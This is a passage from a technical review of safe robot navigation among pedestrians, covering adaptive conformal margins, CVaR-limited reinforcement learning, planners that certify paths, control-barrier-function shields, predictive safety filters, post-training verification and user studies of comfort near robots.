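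Yao and colleagues also trained a constrained policy with straight-line forecasts instead of the learned forecaster. It succeeded in 87.1 per cent of episodes among rushing people and 94.5 per cent among groups, nearly the same as with the learned forecaster. A better forecaster may add little when the margins grow to compensate for poor forecasts.

### CVaR in a small example

Adaptive margins give a policy information about which people's movements are hard to predict, but the constraint still applies to the average cost over all episodes. A limit on conditional value at risk (CVaR) applies only to the worst episodes, and it gets stricter as the designer chooses a smaller share of episodes to count as the worst.

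Suppose a robot makes 20 trips, with a cost of 0.5 on 19 of them and 10.5 on the last, when it gets stuck among a group of schoolchildren. The average cost is 1. At the 95 per cent level, CVaR averages only the worst 5 per cent of trips, which here is one trip, so it is 10.5. At the 90 per cent level, it averages the worst two trips and falls to 5.5. The 95 per cent level also gives a noisier estimate, because it uses only five trips from a batch of 100.

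### Elliptical margins with a CVaR limit

Li, Guo and Li (October 2026) changed both the shape of the margins and the quantity that training limits in *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction*. They observed that forecast errors often lie mainly in one direction. Someone who speeds up or slows down ends up ahead of or behind the forecast position, but rarely far to the side. If errors reach 0.8 m along the path and 0.2 m across it, a circle that covers them has an area of 2.0 square metres, while an ellipse has an area of 0.5.

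To find the ellipse's shape, the method averages the matrices $ee^\top$, where $e$ is the vector of each past error. The ellipse's long axis points in the direction of the largest errors. The average determines only the shape, and the estimators described above set the size. The average starts from a circle that counts as much as an error of 1 m in each direction, so the ellipse stretches slowly. After 20 errors of 0.2 m along the same line, it is only about a third longer than it is wide.

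Training uses PPO-Lagrangian, but the multiplier λ rises when the average cost of the worst 5 per cent of recent episodes (the CVaR) exceeds 8, on a scale where a single step costs at most 3. A PID controller adjusts λ and keeps it at or below 2. The policy update still uses ordinary cost advantages, so CVaR determines how heavily cost counts overall but doesn't single out the moves that lead to the worst episodes. *DiffCVaR* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead applies CVaR to individual actions, through a safety layer that corrects the policy's output. It also trains the policy to choose the risk level and margin to suit the situation.

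Li and colleagues compared their policy with ORCA, the social force model, CrowdNav++ and GenSafeNav. GenSafeNav is the constrained policy with circular margins from Yao and colleagues' 2025 paper. They tested each policy in the usual crowd and in three harder ones. In the crossing flow, 11 or 12 people walk across the robot's route at about 1.8 m/s. In the merging flow, 10 to 14 people converge on a narrow stretch of that route. In the third, three quarters of the people speed up partway through the episode. The table gives success rate, collision rate and navigation time for the three learned policies.

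| Crowd | CrowdNav++ | GenSafeNav | Ellipses and CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 87.6%, 12.4%, 14.0 s | 97.3%, 2.7%, 17.5 s | 97.8%, 2.2%, 17.0 s |
| Crossing flow | 60.6%, 39.4%, 13.0 s | 70.6%, 26.8%, 18.8 s | 77.7%, 21.4%, 17.4 s |
| Merging flow | 62.2%, 35.1%, 29.3 s | 77.4%, 19.9%, 31.7 s | 84.8%, 13.3%, 27.2 s |
| Changing speeds | 53.9%, 45.8%, 13.1 s | 69.8%, 30.1%, 17.8 s | 75.4%, 24.3%, 17.0 s |

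The new policy was safer than GenSafeNav in all three harder crowds, and 0.8 to 4.6 s faster. It took 3 to 4.4 s longer than CrowdNav++ in every crowd except the merging flow. It also intruded more than GenSafeNav in every crowd, for example 6.1 per cent of the time in the merging flow compared with 4.3 per cent. Li and colleagues attribute this to their cost function, which puts avoiding collisions ahead of keeping a wide distance. The robot still hit somebody on about a fifth of its trips through the crossing flow.

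To separate the effects of the two changes, they trained a version with circular margins and the same CVaR training. Changing from circles to ellipses accounted for 5.4 points of success in the crossing flow, 4.2 in the merging flow and 1.0 among people who changed speed. The change in training accounted for 1.7, 3.3 and 4.7 points, respectively.

Ellipses helped only a little among people who changed speed, which is surprising because speeding up causes errors along a person's path. One possible reason is that the method stores past errors in fixed floor coordinates, so the ellipse becomes well aligned for someone who keeps crossing the robot's route in one direction but blurred for someone who turns often.

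The gain from the rest of the training may not come from CVaR, because the circular version also differs from GenSafeNav in its cost formula and its controller for λ. Feeding the average cost instead of CVaR to the circular version's controller, and changing nothing else, would isolate the effect of CVaR. Li and colleagues report the spread across five sets of 250 episodes and don't describe repeated training runs, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

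Li and colleagues also measured coverage, which fell well below its long-run target in difficult moments. Both kinds of margin aimed to cover 90 per cent of one-step errors, but across the whole crossing-flow test, circles covered only 76.7 per cent and ellipses 81.4 per cent. Ten seconds into the episode, circles covered 52 per cent and ellipses 74 per cent. By the twentieth second, both were back at about 90 per cent. They attribute the shortfall to the sudden change in people's movements and to a cap that keeps the margin setting at or below 1 m. Without a cap, the margins might have covered more errors but left the robot less room. The ellipses covered more errors than the circles with 60 per cent less area on average, which probably helps explain the shorter trips.

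### CoCoNav: checking a plan against the margin

A margin can also be built directly into a planner. *CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, August 2026) steers its robot without reinforcement learning. The robot forecasts people's next 12 steps, plans a path over the same period, carries out the first move and plans again.

Earlier planners treated the margins as hard limits, which can make the robot freeze. The original version of adaptive conformal inference adjusts the percentage of past errors that the margin has to cover. After too many misses, that percentage goes above 100, so the margin becomes infinite and no path is acceptable. In Guo and colleagues' tests, a planner of this kind reached its goal in 20 per cent of trips through a crowd of eight people walking in all directions.

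CoCoNav first plans with soft limits, which penalize paths that enter a margin but don't rule them out. It then checks whether the whole path stays outside the margins. If the path fails, it checks simple alternatives, such as slowing down, holding still or braking while turning. If none of these passes, the robot brakes and the program records that it had no certified action. A proportional-integral controller sets the margins based on the misses.

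A single margin has to cover everyone's prediction errors together, so it is the square root of the sum of the squared errors. This avoids the problem of 20 people each having a separate 10 per cent chance of a miss, but the margin grows with the number of people. If 12 people each have an error of 0.2 m, the robot has to keep a margin of 0.69 m from every one of them.

Guo and colleagues prove a limit on how often the robot comes closer to somebody than a required distance:

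$$\text{share of violations}\le\delta+r_T+\text{share of exceptions},$$

where δ is the target miss rate and $r_T$ is an allowance that shrinks as the number of steps $T$ grows. The exceptions are steps on which the robot lost track of somebody or had no certified action. This result concerns actual distances between robot and people, so it is closer to a safety guarantee than coverage of forecast errors is. But $r_T$ shrinks only with the logarithm of $T$. If the controller's saturation constant is 1, the allowance is still about 21 percentage points after 2,000 steps, or 40 seconds at the planner's rate of 50 steps per second. In a crowd where the program rarely finds a certified action, the exceptions can make the limit meaningless, and Guo and colleagues don't report how often that happened.

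The simulations covered three kinds of crowd flow with 4, 8 or 12 people in a 10 m by 10 m area, with ten trips per setting. CoCoNav reached its goal on 83 of 90 trips and collided on two. Against an oncoming flow of eight people, CoCoNav took 39 s, while the planner with hard limits took 102 s and never arrived in time.

In the crowd of eight people walking in all directions, removing the final check shortened trips from 28.8 to 26.8 s and reduced the average closest distance from 0.56 to 0.52 m. With only ten trips per version, the 4 cm difference could be chance. The same method had one collision in ten trips with this crowd in the main test and two in ten in this second experiment. None of the baselines was a learned policy, so the tests can't show whether checking a path against the margins works better than training a policy to react to them.

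## Shields that override the policy's action

CoCoNav checks each of its own plans before the robot moves. A *shield*, also called a safety filter, applies the same kind of check to a learned policy. Unlike a limit on average intrusion, a shield tests the policy's proposed action against a safety rule at each time step. The robot carries out the action if it passes and a safer replacement if it fails.

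A shield can work with any policy, since it needs only the output from the policy. It also needs its own information about where people are and how the robot moves, and its guarantee holds only while that information is correct.

### Blocking actions from a list

Mohammed Alshiekh and co-workers introduced shields to reinforcement learning in 2018. Their method assumes that the robot chooses from a finite list of actions. The designer writes the safety rule in a formal logic and supplies a simplified model of the surroundings. A program then computes in advance the states from which the robot can keep the rule forever, whatever the surroundings do. The shield blocks every action that could take the robot out of those states, including actions that are harmless now but could leave it unable to guarantee that it will keep the rule later.

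This calculation is infeasible for a crowd. The positions and velocities of twenty people make up 80 coordinates, and even with only ten values for each, there are $10^{80}$ states. Robots therefore use shields that check only a short way ahead.

In *Transforming a Quadruped into a Guide Robot for the Visually Impaired*, Kim, Kothari and colleagues (2023) built a shield for a four-legged robot that leads a blind person by a rigid harness. The robot has ten actions, such as stepping forward, stepping sideways or turning by 10°. For each action, the shield predicts where the robot and its user will be one step later and draws an outline around their present and predicted positions. If the laser scanner detects anything inside the outline, the shield treats the action as unsafe.

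The shield then multiplies the probability of each unsafe action by a suppression factor β and rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. With β = 0 the robot never takes an unsafe action, and with β = 1 the shield is off. If the policy gives unsafe actions a combined probability of 80 per cent, the shield reduces it to 67 per cent with β = 0.5 and 29 per cent with β = 0.1.

### The nearest safe velocity

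Most crowd-navigation policies choose from a continuous range of velocities, so there is no list to cross actions off. A *control barrier function* suits this case. It is a function $h$ of the state that is zero or more wherever the robot is safe, and the shield limits how fast it may fall:

$$\dot h\ge-\alpha h,$$

where α is a positive constant. If $h$ falls as fast as this allows, it follows the curve $h_0e^{-\alpha t}$, which approaches zero but never reaches it.

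For a disc-shaped robot and one pedestrian, $h$ can be the gap between their bodies. Let $n$ be the direction from the pedestrian to the robot, $v$ the robot's velocity and $w$ the pedestrian's. The gap changes at the rate $n\cdot(v-w)$, so the speed at which the two approach each other may be at most α times the gap. Among all velocities that meet this condition, the shield picks the one closest to the policy's proposal $v_\pi$:

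$$\min_v\ \tfrac12\|v-v_\pi\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad n\cdot(v-w)\ge-\alpha h.$$

With a single condition, the solution is a formula:

$$v=v_\pi+\max\big(0,\ n\cdot w-\alpha h-n\cdot v_\pi\big)\,n.$$

*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of formula to filter actions in thousands of simulators at once. In a crowd, the shield has one condition per person and usually has to solve the problem numerically.

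Suppose a pedestrian comes round a corner and walks straight at the robot at 1 m/s. The gap is 1.2 m, α is 1 per second, and the policy proposes driving straight on at 1 m/s. The gap would then close at 2 m/s, but the condition allows only 1.2 m/s. The pedestrian accounts for 1 m/s of that, so the shield cuts the robot's speed to 0.2 m/s. At a gap of 1 m the robot has to stop, and at 0.8 m it has to back away at 0.2 m/s.

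The shield changes the robot's velocity only along the line between the robot and the pedestrian. If the policy had proposed 0.8 m/s forward and 0.6 m/s to the side, the shield would reduce the forward speed to 0.2 m/s and keep the sideways speed, so the robot would get out of the way. If the policy keeps proposing to drive straight ahead, the robot ends up reversing in front of the pedestrian, although moving aside would be better for both.

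A larger α makes the shield act later and more abruptly. With α = 2, the shield allows the robot to keep driving straight until the gap narrows to 1 m.

The calculation assumes that the robot can change speed instantly, as it can in CrowdNav. A real robot that brakes at 1 m/s² needs 0.8 s to slow from 1 to 0.2 m/s. In that time the two approach each other by 1.28 m, which is more than the gap. For robots with limited acceleration, Zhang, Jahanshahi and colleagues (2026), in *Can I join you?*, use a condition that includes the second derivative of the barrier:

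$$\ddot h+(\alpha_1+\alpha_2)\dot h+\alpha_1\alpha_2h\ge0.$$

In the head-on example with both constants at 1, this shield starts braking at a gap of 4 m, compared with 2 m for the velocity version. The robot therefore has to detect the pedestrian earlier, which it can't do if the pedestrian has just come round a corner.

Checking only at fixed time steps adds another error. If the shield checks every 0.25 s and the pedestrian speeds up by 0.5 m/s just after a check, the gap at the next check can be up to 0.125 m smaller than the shield predicted. Yang and colleagues prove that the continuous condition carries over to a simulator that moves in steps, apart from an error that vanishes as the steps get shorter. They recommend steps of about 0.01 s or less.

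The barrier also does not account for courtesy, because it depends only on geometry. When a robot drives between two people who are talking, at the midpoint it is moving neither towards nor away from either of them, so the shield allows full speed there.

### Keeping a way to stop

A robot can have a clear gap in front of it and still be unable to avoid a collision, which is the starting point of *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026). Whether the robot can avoid one depends on its speed, braking power and sensor range, and on how obstacles move. For example, a robot moving at 1 m/s that brakes at 1 m/s² needs 0.5 m to stop, so it will hit a wall 0.4 m ahead unless it can steer away in time.

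A *predictive shield* deals with this by always keeping a stopping manoeuvre available. Kim Wabersich and Melanie Zeilinger published a general version in 2021, in which the filter plans a short path that ends in a state known to be safe. For a robot on the ground, the simplest such state is a standstill, and each check has four steps:

1. Simulate one time step of the proposed action.
2. From the resulting state, simulate braking to a standstill.
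3. Compare the whole movement with every place that a person could reach in the meantime.
4. If the two don't overlap, carry out the action and store the braking manoeuvre. If they do, carry out the manoeuvre stored at the previous step.

The robot therefore always has a fallback stop that has already passed the check. A planner that only keeps the next few seconds free of collisions has no such fallback, and its path may end with the robot moving at full speed just in front of a person.

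The guarantee is that the robot will be standing still before anyone can reach it. A person may still walk into it. Let $v$ be the robot's speed, $u$ the highest speed at which people walk, $a$ the braking deceleration and τ the delay before braking starts. The gap that the robot needs to a person straight ahead is

$$(v+u)\tau+\frac{v^2}{2a}+\frac{uv}{a}.$$

A robot moving at 1 m/s that brakes at 1 m/s² after a 0.25 s delay needs 2.6 m of clearance to stop before a person walking towards it at 1.5 m/s reaches it. If 20 people are scattered at random over the 12 m by 12 m area of the dense CrowdNav test, the nearest is on average about 0.7 m from the robot's body. If that person could turn towards the robot at any moment, the shield would limit the robot to about 0.2 m/s.

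A designer can make the robot faster by having the shield avoid each person's forecast path, plus an error margin, instead of every place the person could reach. Kegan Strawn, Nora Ayanian and Lars Lindemann did this in 2023 with a conformal predictive safety filter. It forecasts the paths of nearby people or robots and uses conformal prediction to put a region around each forecast. A learned filter then follows the original policy as closely as it can while staying out of these regions. In their simulated tests, the filter reduced collisions without making the regions too wide to be useful.

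This makes the guarantee probabilistic, and the probability applies to the forecasts. As with other conformal margins, the guarantee holds only while people behave as they did in the calibration data, and they may react differently once the filter changes how the robot drives. The filter is also a learned network, so it may steer the robot into a region even when that region is drawn correctly.

| Shield | Guarantee | People | Sensing | Braking |
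|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed actions, one step ahead | No contact in the next step | Hardly move within a step | Detects everything nearby | Robot moves exactly as listed |
| Barrier on the gap | Gap never reaches zero | Known velocity, and never faster than the robot can retreat | Exact positions and velocities | Speed changes instantly |
| Barrier with acceleration | Gap never reaches zero | Known velocity, constant between checks | Reaches far enough to start braking early | Acceleration within a known limit |
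| Stored stopping manoeuvre | Robot stands still before anyone reaches it | Never exceed a stated top speed | Detects everybody within stopping range | Never weaker than assumed |
| Conformal filter | Regions contain people at a chosen rate | Behave as in the calibration data | Tracks everybody | Robot can follow the corrected action |

Derajić combines barriers with safe continuation. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a numerical method, calculates whether the robot can still avoid a collision from each state, but it is too slow to run while the robot drives, so Derajić trains networks on its solutions in advance. Each network predicts a correction that is never negative, and the shield subtracts it from the measured distance. So even a badly wrong network can't mark the inside of a detected obstacle as safe, though it can make the correction too small and let the robot approach too fast.

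### When no action is safe

A single fast walker can leave a shield without a safe action. If the robot's top speed is 1 m/s and a person walks toward it at 1.5 m/s, no action satisfies the gap barrier with α = 1 once the gap is below 0.5 m. In the SoNIC crowd, many people can walk faster than the robot.

Several people can do the same at lower speeds. Suppose one pedestrian is 0.8 m ahead of the robot and another is 0.8 m behind it, both walking towards it at 1 m/s. The condition for the first requires the robot to move back at 0.2 m/s or more, and the condition for the second requires it to move forward at 0.2 m/s or more, so no velocity satisfies both. Yet the robot could escape by moving sideways at 1 m/s, with about 0.4 m to spare. The gap barrier rules this out because, at the first instant, a sideways move doesn't reduce the speed at which either gap closes.

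Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DODGER*, use a barrier that takes sideways motion into account. With $s$ for the speed at which the robot and the other body approach each other and $c$ for their relative speed across that line, it is

$$h=\mu+\lambda c^2-s,$$

where μ and λ depend on their distance and relative speed. The robot may approach faster if it is also moving across. Even with this barrier, 0.4 per cent of the optimisation problems in training had no solution. The program solved 50 of these problems per second of simulated driving, so that is one every five seconds on average, though they probably came in bursts.

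When no command satisfies the barrier conditions, the shield must still send the robot one. Park and colleagues let the optimization program violate the conditions slightly, with a penalty, so it always returns a command but no longer guarantees safety. A predictive shield uses the stopping plan it has stored. Other shields halt the robot. Halting doesn't satisfy the conditions either, because people may keep walking towards the robot, but it is usually the least harmful choice.

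A shield that halts the robot often causes it to freeze. Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters*. They tested an older filter, NeRF-CBF, which tries random variations of the policy's command and stops the robot if none of them passes. In a simulated lobby with one walking person, the unfiltered policy never ran out of time. With NeRF-CBF, it ran out of time in 54 per cent of trials, and its success rate fell from 65 to 22 per cent. Collisions with the person fell only from 31 to 23 per cent of trials. This was a hard test for NeRF-CBF, which was designed for scenes where nothing moves, but it shows that a shield can greatly reduce a robot's success rate while preventing few collisions.

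### Adding a shield to a finished policy

A policy trained without a shield has learned that driving forward moves the robot forward. A shield added after training may block that action and keep the robot where it is. If the people nearby are also standing still, the policy's next observation is the same, so it chooses the same action and the shield blocks it again. The policy would have needed training on such situations to learn to go around the people.

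In practice, adding a shield to a trained policy has worked better than this suggests. Kim and colleagues tested the guide robot in simulated buildings. With exact sensors, a policy trained without the shield completed 32 per cent of episodes without a collision. Turning on the shield after training, with β = 0, raised this to 92 per cent. With noisy sensors, it raised the figure from 52 to 72 per cent.

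Yoo and colleagues added a filter to three already trained, camera-based policies. The filter is a neural network that takes three recent camera images, the robot's speed and the proposed command, and returns a corrected command. They trained it to copy a barrier filter that had access to exact positions in a simulator. The barrier filter considers only people who appear in at least one of those three images, so the network never has to imitate a reaction to someone absent from its input.

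They trained the network on states from both unfiltered and filtered robots, because the two kinds of robot reach different states. The table averages their simulated results over three policies and three places, with 100 trials for each combination.

| Filter | Reached goal | Hit the person | Hit something else | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9% | 21.6% | 25.4% | 4.1% |
| Barrier filter with exact positions | 76.8% | 7.3% | 1.2% | 14.7% |
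| Camera filter | 74.0% | 10.8% | 3.1% | 12.1% |
| Camera filter, no margin for walking speed | 73.6% | 15.3% | 1.9% | 9.2% |

The camera filter halved the collisions with the person and tripled the timeouts. The margin in the last two rows allows for errors in the person's estimated velocity. It is wider along the direction of walking than across it, because people change speed more readily than direction. Removing the margin prevented some timeouts but raised collisions with the person by nearly half.

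Even the filter with exact positions let the robot hit the person in 7.3 per cent of trials. When the person leaves the camera's view, the filter relies on an old estimate of their position, which no barrier can correct. A further weakness of the camera filter is that its network has no examples of what to do when the original filter finds no safe action, because Yoo and colleagues removed cases where the optimisation failed from the training data.

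### Training with the shield on

Training with a shield that will stay on in use lets the policy meet the same situations in both, and the robot has few collisions while it learns. But the reward then doesn't reflect the mistakes that the shield corrects. In the head-on example, the shield turns every proposed speed between 0.2 and 1 m/s into 0.2 m/s. These proposals all produce the same movement and reward, so PPO gets no signal to favor the safe one, and a policy that always drives straight at people can receive as much reward as a careful one.

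Yang and colleagues measured the effect in a square arena with fixed round obstacles. They trained four policies and tested them in 1,000 random layouts. The table gives the share of layouts in which the robot reached its goal.

| Training | Filter on in use | Filter off in use |
|---|---|---|
| Neither filter nor penalty | – | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

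The policy that trained with the filter alone did very well with the filter on. Without the filter, it did worse than the policy that had never had one, and failed in three layouts out of five. A designer who looked only at the first column would not see this. The policy's dependence on the filter matters even if the designer plans to keep the filter on, because the filter can't react to a person the sensors miss, and the policy then has to avoid that person unaided.

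Very strict shielding can also stop a policy from learning at all. The table shows how often the guide robot finished an episode without a collision after training with different suppression factors. The shield was fully on in every test except those in the last row.

| β in training | Exact sensors | Noisy sensors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unsafe actions never happen) | Training failed | Training failed |
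| 0.1 | 96% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 84% |
| 0.9 | 88% | 64% |
| 1 (no shield in training) | 92% | 72% |
| 1, and no shield in the test | 32% | 52% |

Kim and colleagues think training failed at β = 0 because the robot explored too little. With noisy sensors, mild suppression gave the best result. It leaves unsafe actions possible but less likely, so the robot could experience both what the shield does and what happens when the shield is wrong.

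The failure at β = 0 is the firmest result because it occurred with both kinds of sensor. The ranking of the other settings is less certain. All the rates are multiples of 4 per cent, which suggests 25 or 50 test episodes for each setting. With 50, the difference between 84 and 72 per cent is only six episodes. One would also expect the results to change steadily with β if it alone explained them, but they don't. For a robot with ten actions in a building without other pedestrians, the results show that a mild setting is worth trying.

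### Penalties for being corrected

To give the policy a reason to be careful, the designer can charge it whenever the shield steps in. Yang and colleagues add two terms to the reward:

$$r=\min\big(0,\ n\cdot(v_\pi-w)+\alpha h\big)+\exp\Big(-\frac{\|v_\pi-v_{\text{safe}}\|^2}{\sigma^2}\Big)-1,$$

written here for one pedestrian, with $w=0$ for their fixed obstacles. The first is a barrier term, which measures how far the proposal breaks the barrier condition. The second is an intervention penalty, which grows with the size of the correction but never exceeds 1. Both use the policy's proposal and not the corrected velocity, so the reward again distinguishes a reckless proposal from a safe one.

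In the head-on example, the proposal breaks the condition by 0.8 m/s and the correction is also 0.8 m/s. With σ = 0.5, as in their tests, the terms are −0.8 and −0.92. Multiplied by their weight of 100, these add up to a penalty of 172 for a single step. A step at full speed towards the goal earns 20, so the penalty cancels the reward from almost nine such steps.

In these tests, most of the benefit of training came from the penalty. When the policies ran without the filter, the one trained with the penalty alone succeeded 91.9 per cent of the time and the one trained with both the penalty and the filter 92.7 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Under random disturbances, the figures were 87.6 and 91.7 per cent, so training with the filter may make the policy more robust. Keeping the filter on after training reduced failures from 7.3 to 1.0 per cent for the policy trained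 with both.

The policy with neither filter nor penalty is a weak baseline. Its reward subtracts only 1 for a collision, a twentieth of the reward for one step at full speed, although a crash also prevents any further progress rewards. A larger collision penalty might have brought its results closer to those of the other policies. The designer also has to choose a fixed weight for an intervention penalty, as with any other penalty.

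Park and colleagues go further and have the robot always carry out the policy's own action in training, while the filter only calculates what it would have done. Training uses this calculation to add the intervention penalty to the reward and, after a serious violation, to remove up to a quarter of the positive rewards from that step on. Penalties such as the one for a collision keep their full size because a separate critic handles them. The robot acts without correction so that the policy can learn from the consequences of its mistakes, which it would never see if the filter corrected them.

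Park and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid robot to reach a goal among 20 moving obstacles and compared their method with two versions of Yang's. With obstacles moving at up to 0.6 m/s, Park's method reached a 95 per cent success rate after 114 million training steps. The version of Yang's method that applied a penalty for only the most critical obstacle took 277 million steps to reach the same rate. The version that added up penalties over all obstacles had reached only 72 per cent after 600 million steps. With obstacles moving at up to 0.8 m/s, only Park's method reached 95 per cent.

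How the penalties combine therefore mattered at least as much as what controls the robot during training. The comparison with the better of Yang's two versions doesn't isolate the effect of control either, because Park's method also treats rewards differently. A separate test supports Park's explanation more directly. It compared what the critic had learned with a reachability calculation, using a simple simulated car and one obstacle. Over five training runs, the critic identified 95 per cent of the unsafe states when the car had carried out its own actions and 71 per cent when it had carried out corrected ones.

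The choice of barrier can cause freezing even when the robot runs without a shield. Park and colleagues tried a *collision cone* barrier, which treats any velocity that would eventually lead to a collision as unsafe, however far off the collision. The resulting policy learned the shield's excessive caution from the penalties. It collided in 1 per cent of episodes and ran out of time in 76 per cent.

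### Tests with people and tests with obstacles

Testing a shield against moving obstacles in a simulator shows whether its calculations work, but not how the robot copes with people who hesitate, speed up, or walk in pairs that the sensors can't separate into two people. The studies differ a good deal in how fully they test for such behavior.

| Study | Simulation | Real robot | Shield active on the real robot |
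|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, 2023 | Buildings, with the guided user | One blindfolded user, three routes | Yes |
| Yang and colleagues, 2025 | Fixed obstacles | Fixed obstacles and stairs | No |
| Park and colleagues, 2026 | 20 moving obstacles | Five pedestrians | No |
| Yoo and colleagues, 2026 | One walking person | Five people, 180 episodes | Yes, in half the episodes |

Yoo and colleagues provide the best evidence that a shield protects people near a real robot. They ran 90 episodes with their camera filter and 90 without, split equally among three policies and three places. In total, the robot hit a person in 29 episodes without the filter and 10 with it. Collisions with other things fell from 22 to 9, while timeouts rose from 2 to 9. The drop in collisions is too large to be luck. But the filtered robot still hit someone in one episode in nine, and the policies were poor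 to begin with, reaching the goal in only 37 of 90 episodes without the filter.

The guide robot's user, a sighted person wearing an eye mask, walked three routes of 121 to 146 m without a collision. The test assessed whether the robot protected its user and did not measure how bystanders fared.

In one run, Park and colleagues' humanoid reached its goal among five pedestrians without touching anyone. In training, the obstacles moved at no more than 0.8 m/s, well below normal walking speed, and the robot measured one of the five pedestrians at 0.9 m/s. The barrier fell below zero three times. The detector caused two of these drops, first by mistaking two people for one and later by assigning a false velocity to someone who was almost standing still. A shield would have reacted to these errors as if they were correct readings and might have braked or swerved for no reason. One successful run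 can't show how often such errors would end in a collision.

### Checking the policy after training

A designer can also examine the finished policy instead of correcting its actions while the robot drives. *Reachability verification* calculates the range of outputs a network could produce if its inputs were slightly wrong. He et al. apply it to the policies from their comparison of average and tail costs, in an arena with fixed obstacles. For each state on a recorded trip, they let every sensor reading vary by up to 0.01 and calculate guaranteed bounds on the speed and turning rate the network could output. They then take nine combinations within those bounds, simulate each for one time step, and count the state as safe if none leads to a collision. The *safety rate* is the share of states counted as safe.

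Only the bounds are proven. The nine combinations are a sample, and each check covers one time step, so a state can pass even though the robot is heading for a collision two steps later. The calculation takes about 2.5 s per state, far too long for a shield, and works only for small networks (He and colleagues used 26 units per layer). Among pedestrians, the check would also need a forecast of their positions.

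He and colleagues argue that verification finds risks that average cost does not reflect. One policy trained with a limit on average cost had a lower average cost than theirs, but also a lower safety rate, 97.4 compared with 99.1 per cent. The safety rate can also mislead, because it counts time steps and the few dangerous steps before a crash hardly affect it. A policy trained without any constraint had a higher safety rate than the policy with the average-cost limit, at 98.4 per cent, but collided in 15 per cent of episodes compared with 4 per cent.

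The same thing happened when they moved their policy to a real robot and ran 500 trials among fixed obstacles in a laboratory. Collisions rose from 1.7 to 8.0 per cent, while the safety rate stayed at about 99 per cent.

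## Comfort as people report it and tests on real robots

People probably feel safer around a robot that rarely enters the zones around them, but confirming this requires asking them, which few of the studies described so far did. Two recent experiments collected ratings, one with a virtual agent and one with a real robot. Neither tested a policy trained with a limit on intrusion, so they provide only indirect evidence about whether such a limit makes people more comfortable.

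### A virtual agent passing people who stand still

Kou and colleagues recruited 30 university students and staff aged 18 to 29. Each participant wore a virtual-reality headset and took the place of somebody standing in a scene, alone or with two others, some of whom faced each other. A virtual agent walked past, and the participant rated their comfort from 1 to 5. Each of the 50 scenes had three versions of the agent's path, one from the policy trained with the discomfort field, one from ORCA and one from COMPANION, a rule-based planner from 2009.

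The policy's paths scored 4.21 on average, 1.12 points more than those of the better planner. The source of the path accounted for roughly half of the variation in ratings (generalised eta squared 0.53). The policy's paths scored higher than the planners' both in scenes with one person and in scenes with three.

The two planners were weak baselines for comfort, though. ORCA leaves only enough room to avoid contact, and the people in these scenes stood still instead of doing their half of the avoidance. Kou and colleagues didn't test a learned policy with a plain distance penalty, so we can't tell from the ratings whether people valued the field itself or would have liked any path that gave them more room.

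The experiment also left out much of what can make a robot unpleasant to meet. The agent moved in equal 45 cm steps, which made its paths jagged, and Kou and colleagues smoothed the paths before participants saw them. Participants never experienced the agent braking late or hesitating, and since they couldn't walk, it couldn't get in their way.

### A real robot meeting people in a hallway

Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026), in *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions*, had 32 people, with an average age of 26, each walk towards a real wheeled robot 15 times in a hallway 3.2 m wide. In five passes, the robot used the social force model, where the push away from a person depends mainly on distance. In another five, the push depended on the *projected time to collision*, which is the distance to the person divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In the remaining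 five, an operator steered the robot by remote control at a fixed speed, 1.4 m/s for half of the participants and 2.8 m/s for the other half.

The researchers told participants that the robot always drove itself. After each pass, participants rated their comfort and the robot's smoothness, distance and speed on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows the average ratings for each kind of pass.

| Control | Speed near the person | Shortest time to collision | Closest distance | Comfort | Smoothness | Rating of distance |
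|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance-based | 1.85 m/s | 0.58 s | 0.73 m | 2.97 | 3.92 | 2.86 |
| Time-based | 0.72 m/s | 1.01 s | 0.99 m | 3.52 | 3.51 | 3.66 |
| Operator, 1.4 m/s | 1.42 m/s | 0.71 s | 0.95 m | 4.04 | 4.43 | 3.81 |
| Operator, 2.8 m/s | 2.85 m/s | 0.53 s | 1.02 m | 3.54 | 4.31 | 3.55 |

Of the two autonomous robots, the time-based one stayed 0.26 m farther from people (a standardised difference of 1.31), and people also found it more comfortable. The effect size for comfort was 0.88, on a scale where 1 means that everyone who rated the two robots differently preferred the same one. But the time-based robot also passed at less than half the speed of the other, so we can't separate the effect of the extra distance from that of the lower speed.

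The agreement does not hold among the other three kinds of pass. In all three, the robot stayed about 1 m from the person, and people rated the distance about equally, yet comfort ratings ranged from 3.52 to 4.04. People were no more comfortable with the time-based robot than with one that an operator steered past them at four times the speed. Only 16 people experienced both, so the test could have missed a moderate difference. Still, if only speed and distance mattered, people should have been clearly more comfortable with the much slower robot.

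The way the time-based robot slowed down may explain this. In one recorded pass, it braked from 2.5 to 0.2 m/s before it started to steer around the person. In an outdoor trial among several pedestrians, it stopped, backed up slightly and readjusted before moving on. This kind of hesitation doesn't lower a score based on distance, but participants rated the time-based robot the least smooth of the four.

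Jafari and colleagues conclude that comfort depends on smoothness as well as on distance and time to collision. That is plausible, but smoothness can't fully explain comfort, because people rated the distance-based robot smoother but less comfortable than the time-based one. The smoothness scores are also opinions from the same questionnaire as the comfort scores, so people who felt at ease may have scored the robot higher on every question.

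Their results also show how a calculated comfort score can mislead. The time-based robot scores higher than the slower remote-controlled one (0.62 to 0.50) on their "comfort metric", which is computed from the shortest time to collision. But the people who met both robots preferred the remote-controlled one. The evidence for that preference is borderline (p = 0.05, in one of six comparisons for each question), but it doesn't support the metric's ranking. Within each of these two robots' passes, a longer time to collision was moderately associated with higher reported comfort. For the other two robots, the relationship was not significant.

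The participants were volunteers, 20 of whom already knew mobile robots, and before the trials they rated their trust in such robots at an average of 3.84 out of 5. A less enthusiastic group might have given lower ratings throughout. The closest distances may also be slightly too large, because the robot measured them with its own camera and the person left its view at about the moment of passing.

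### What the standard measures leave out

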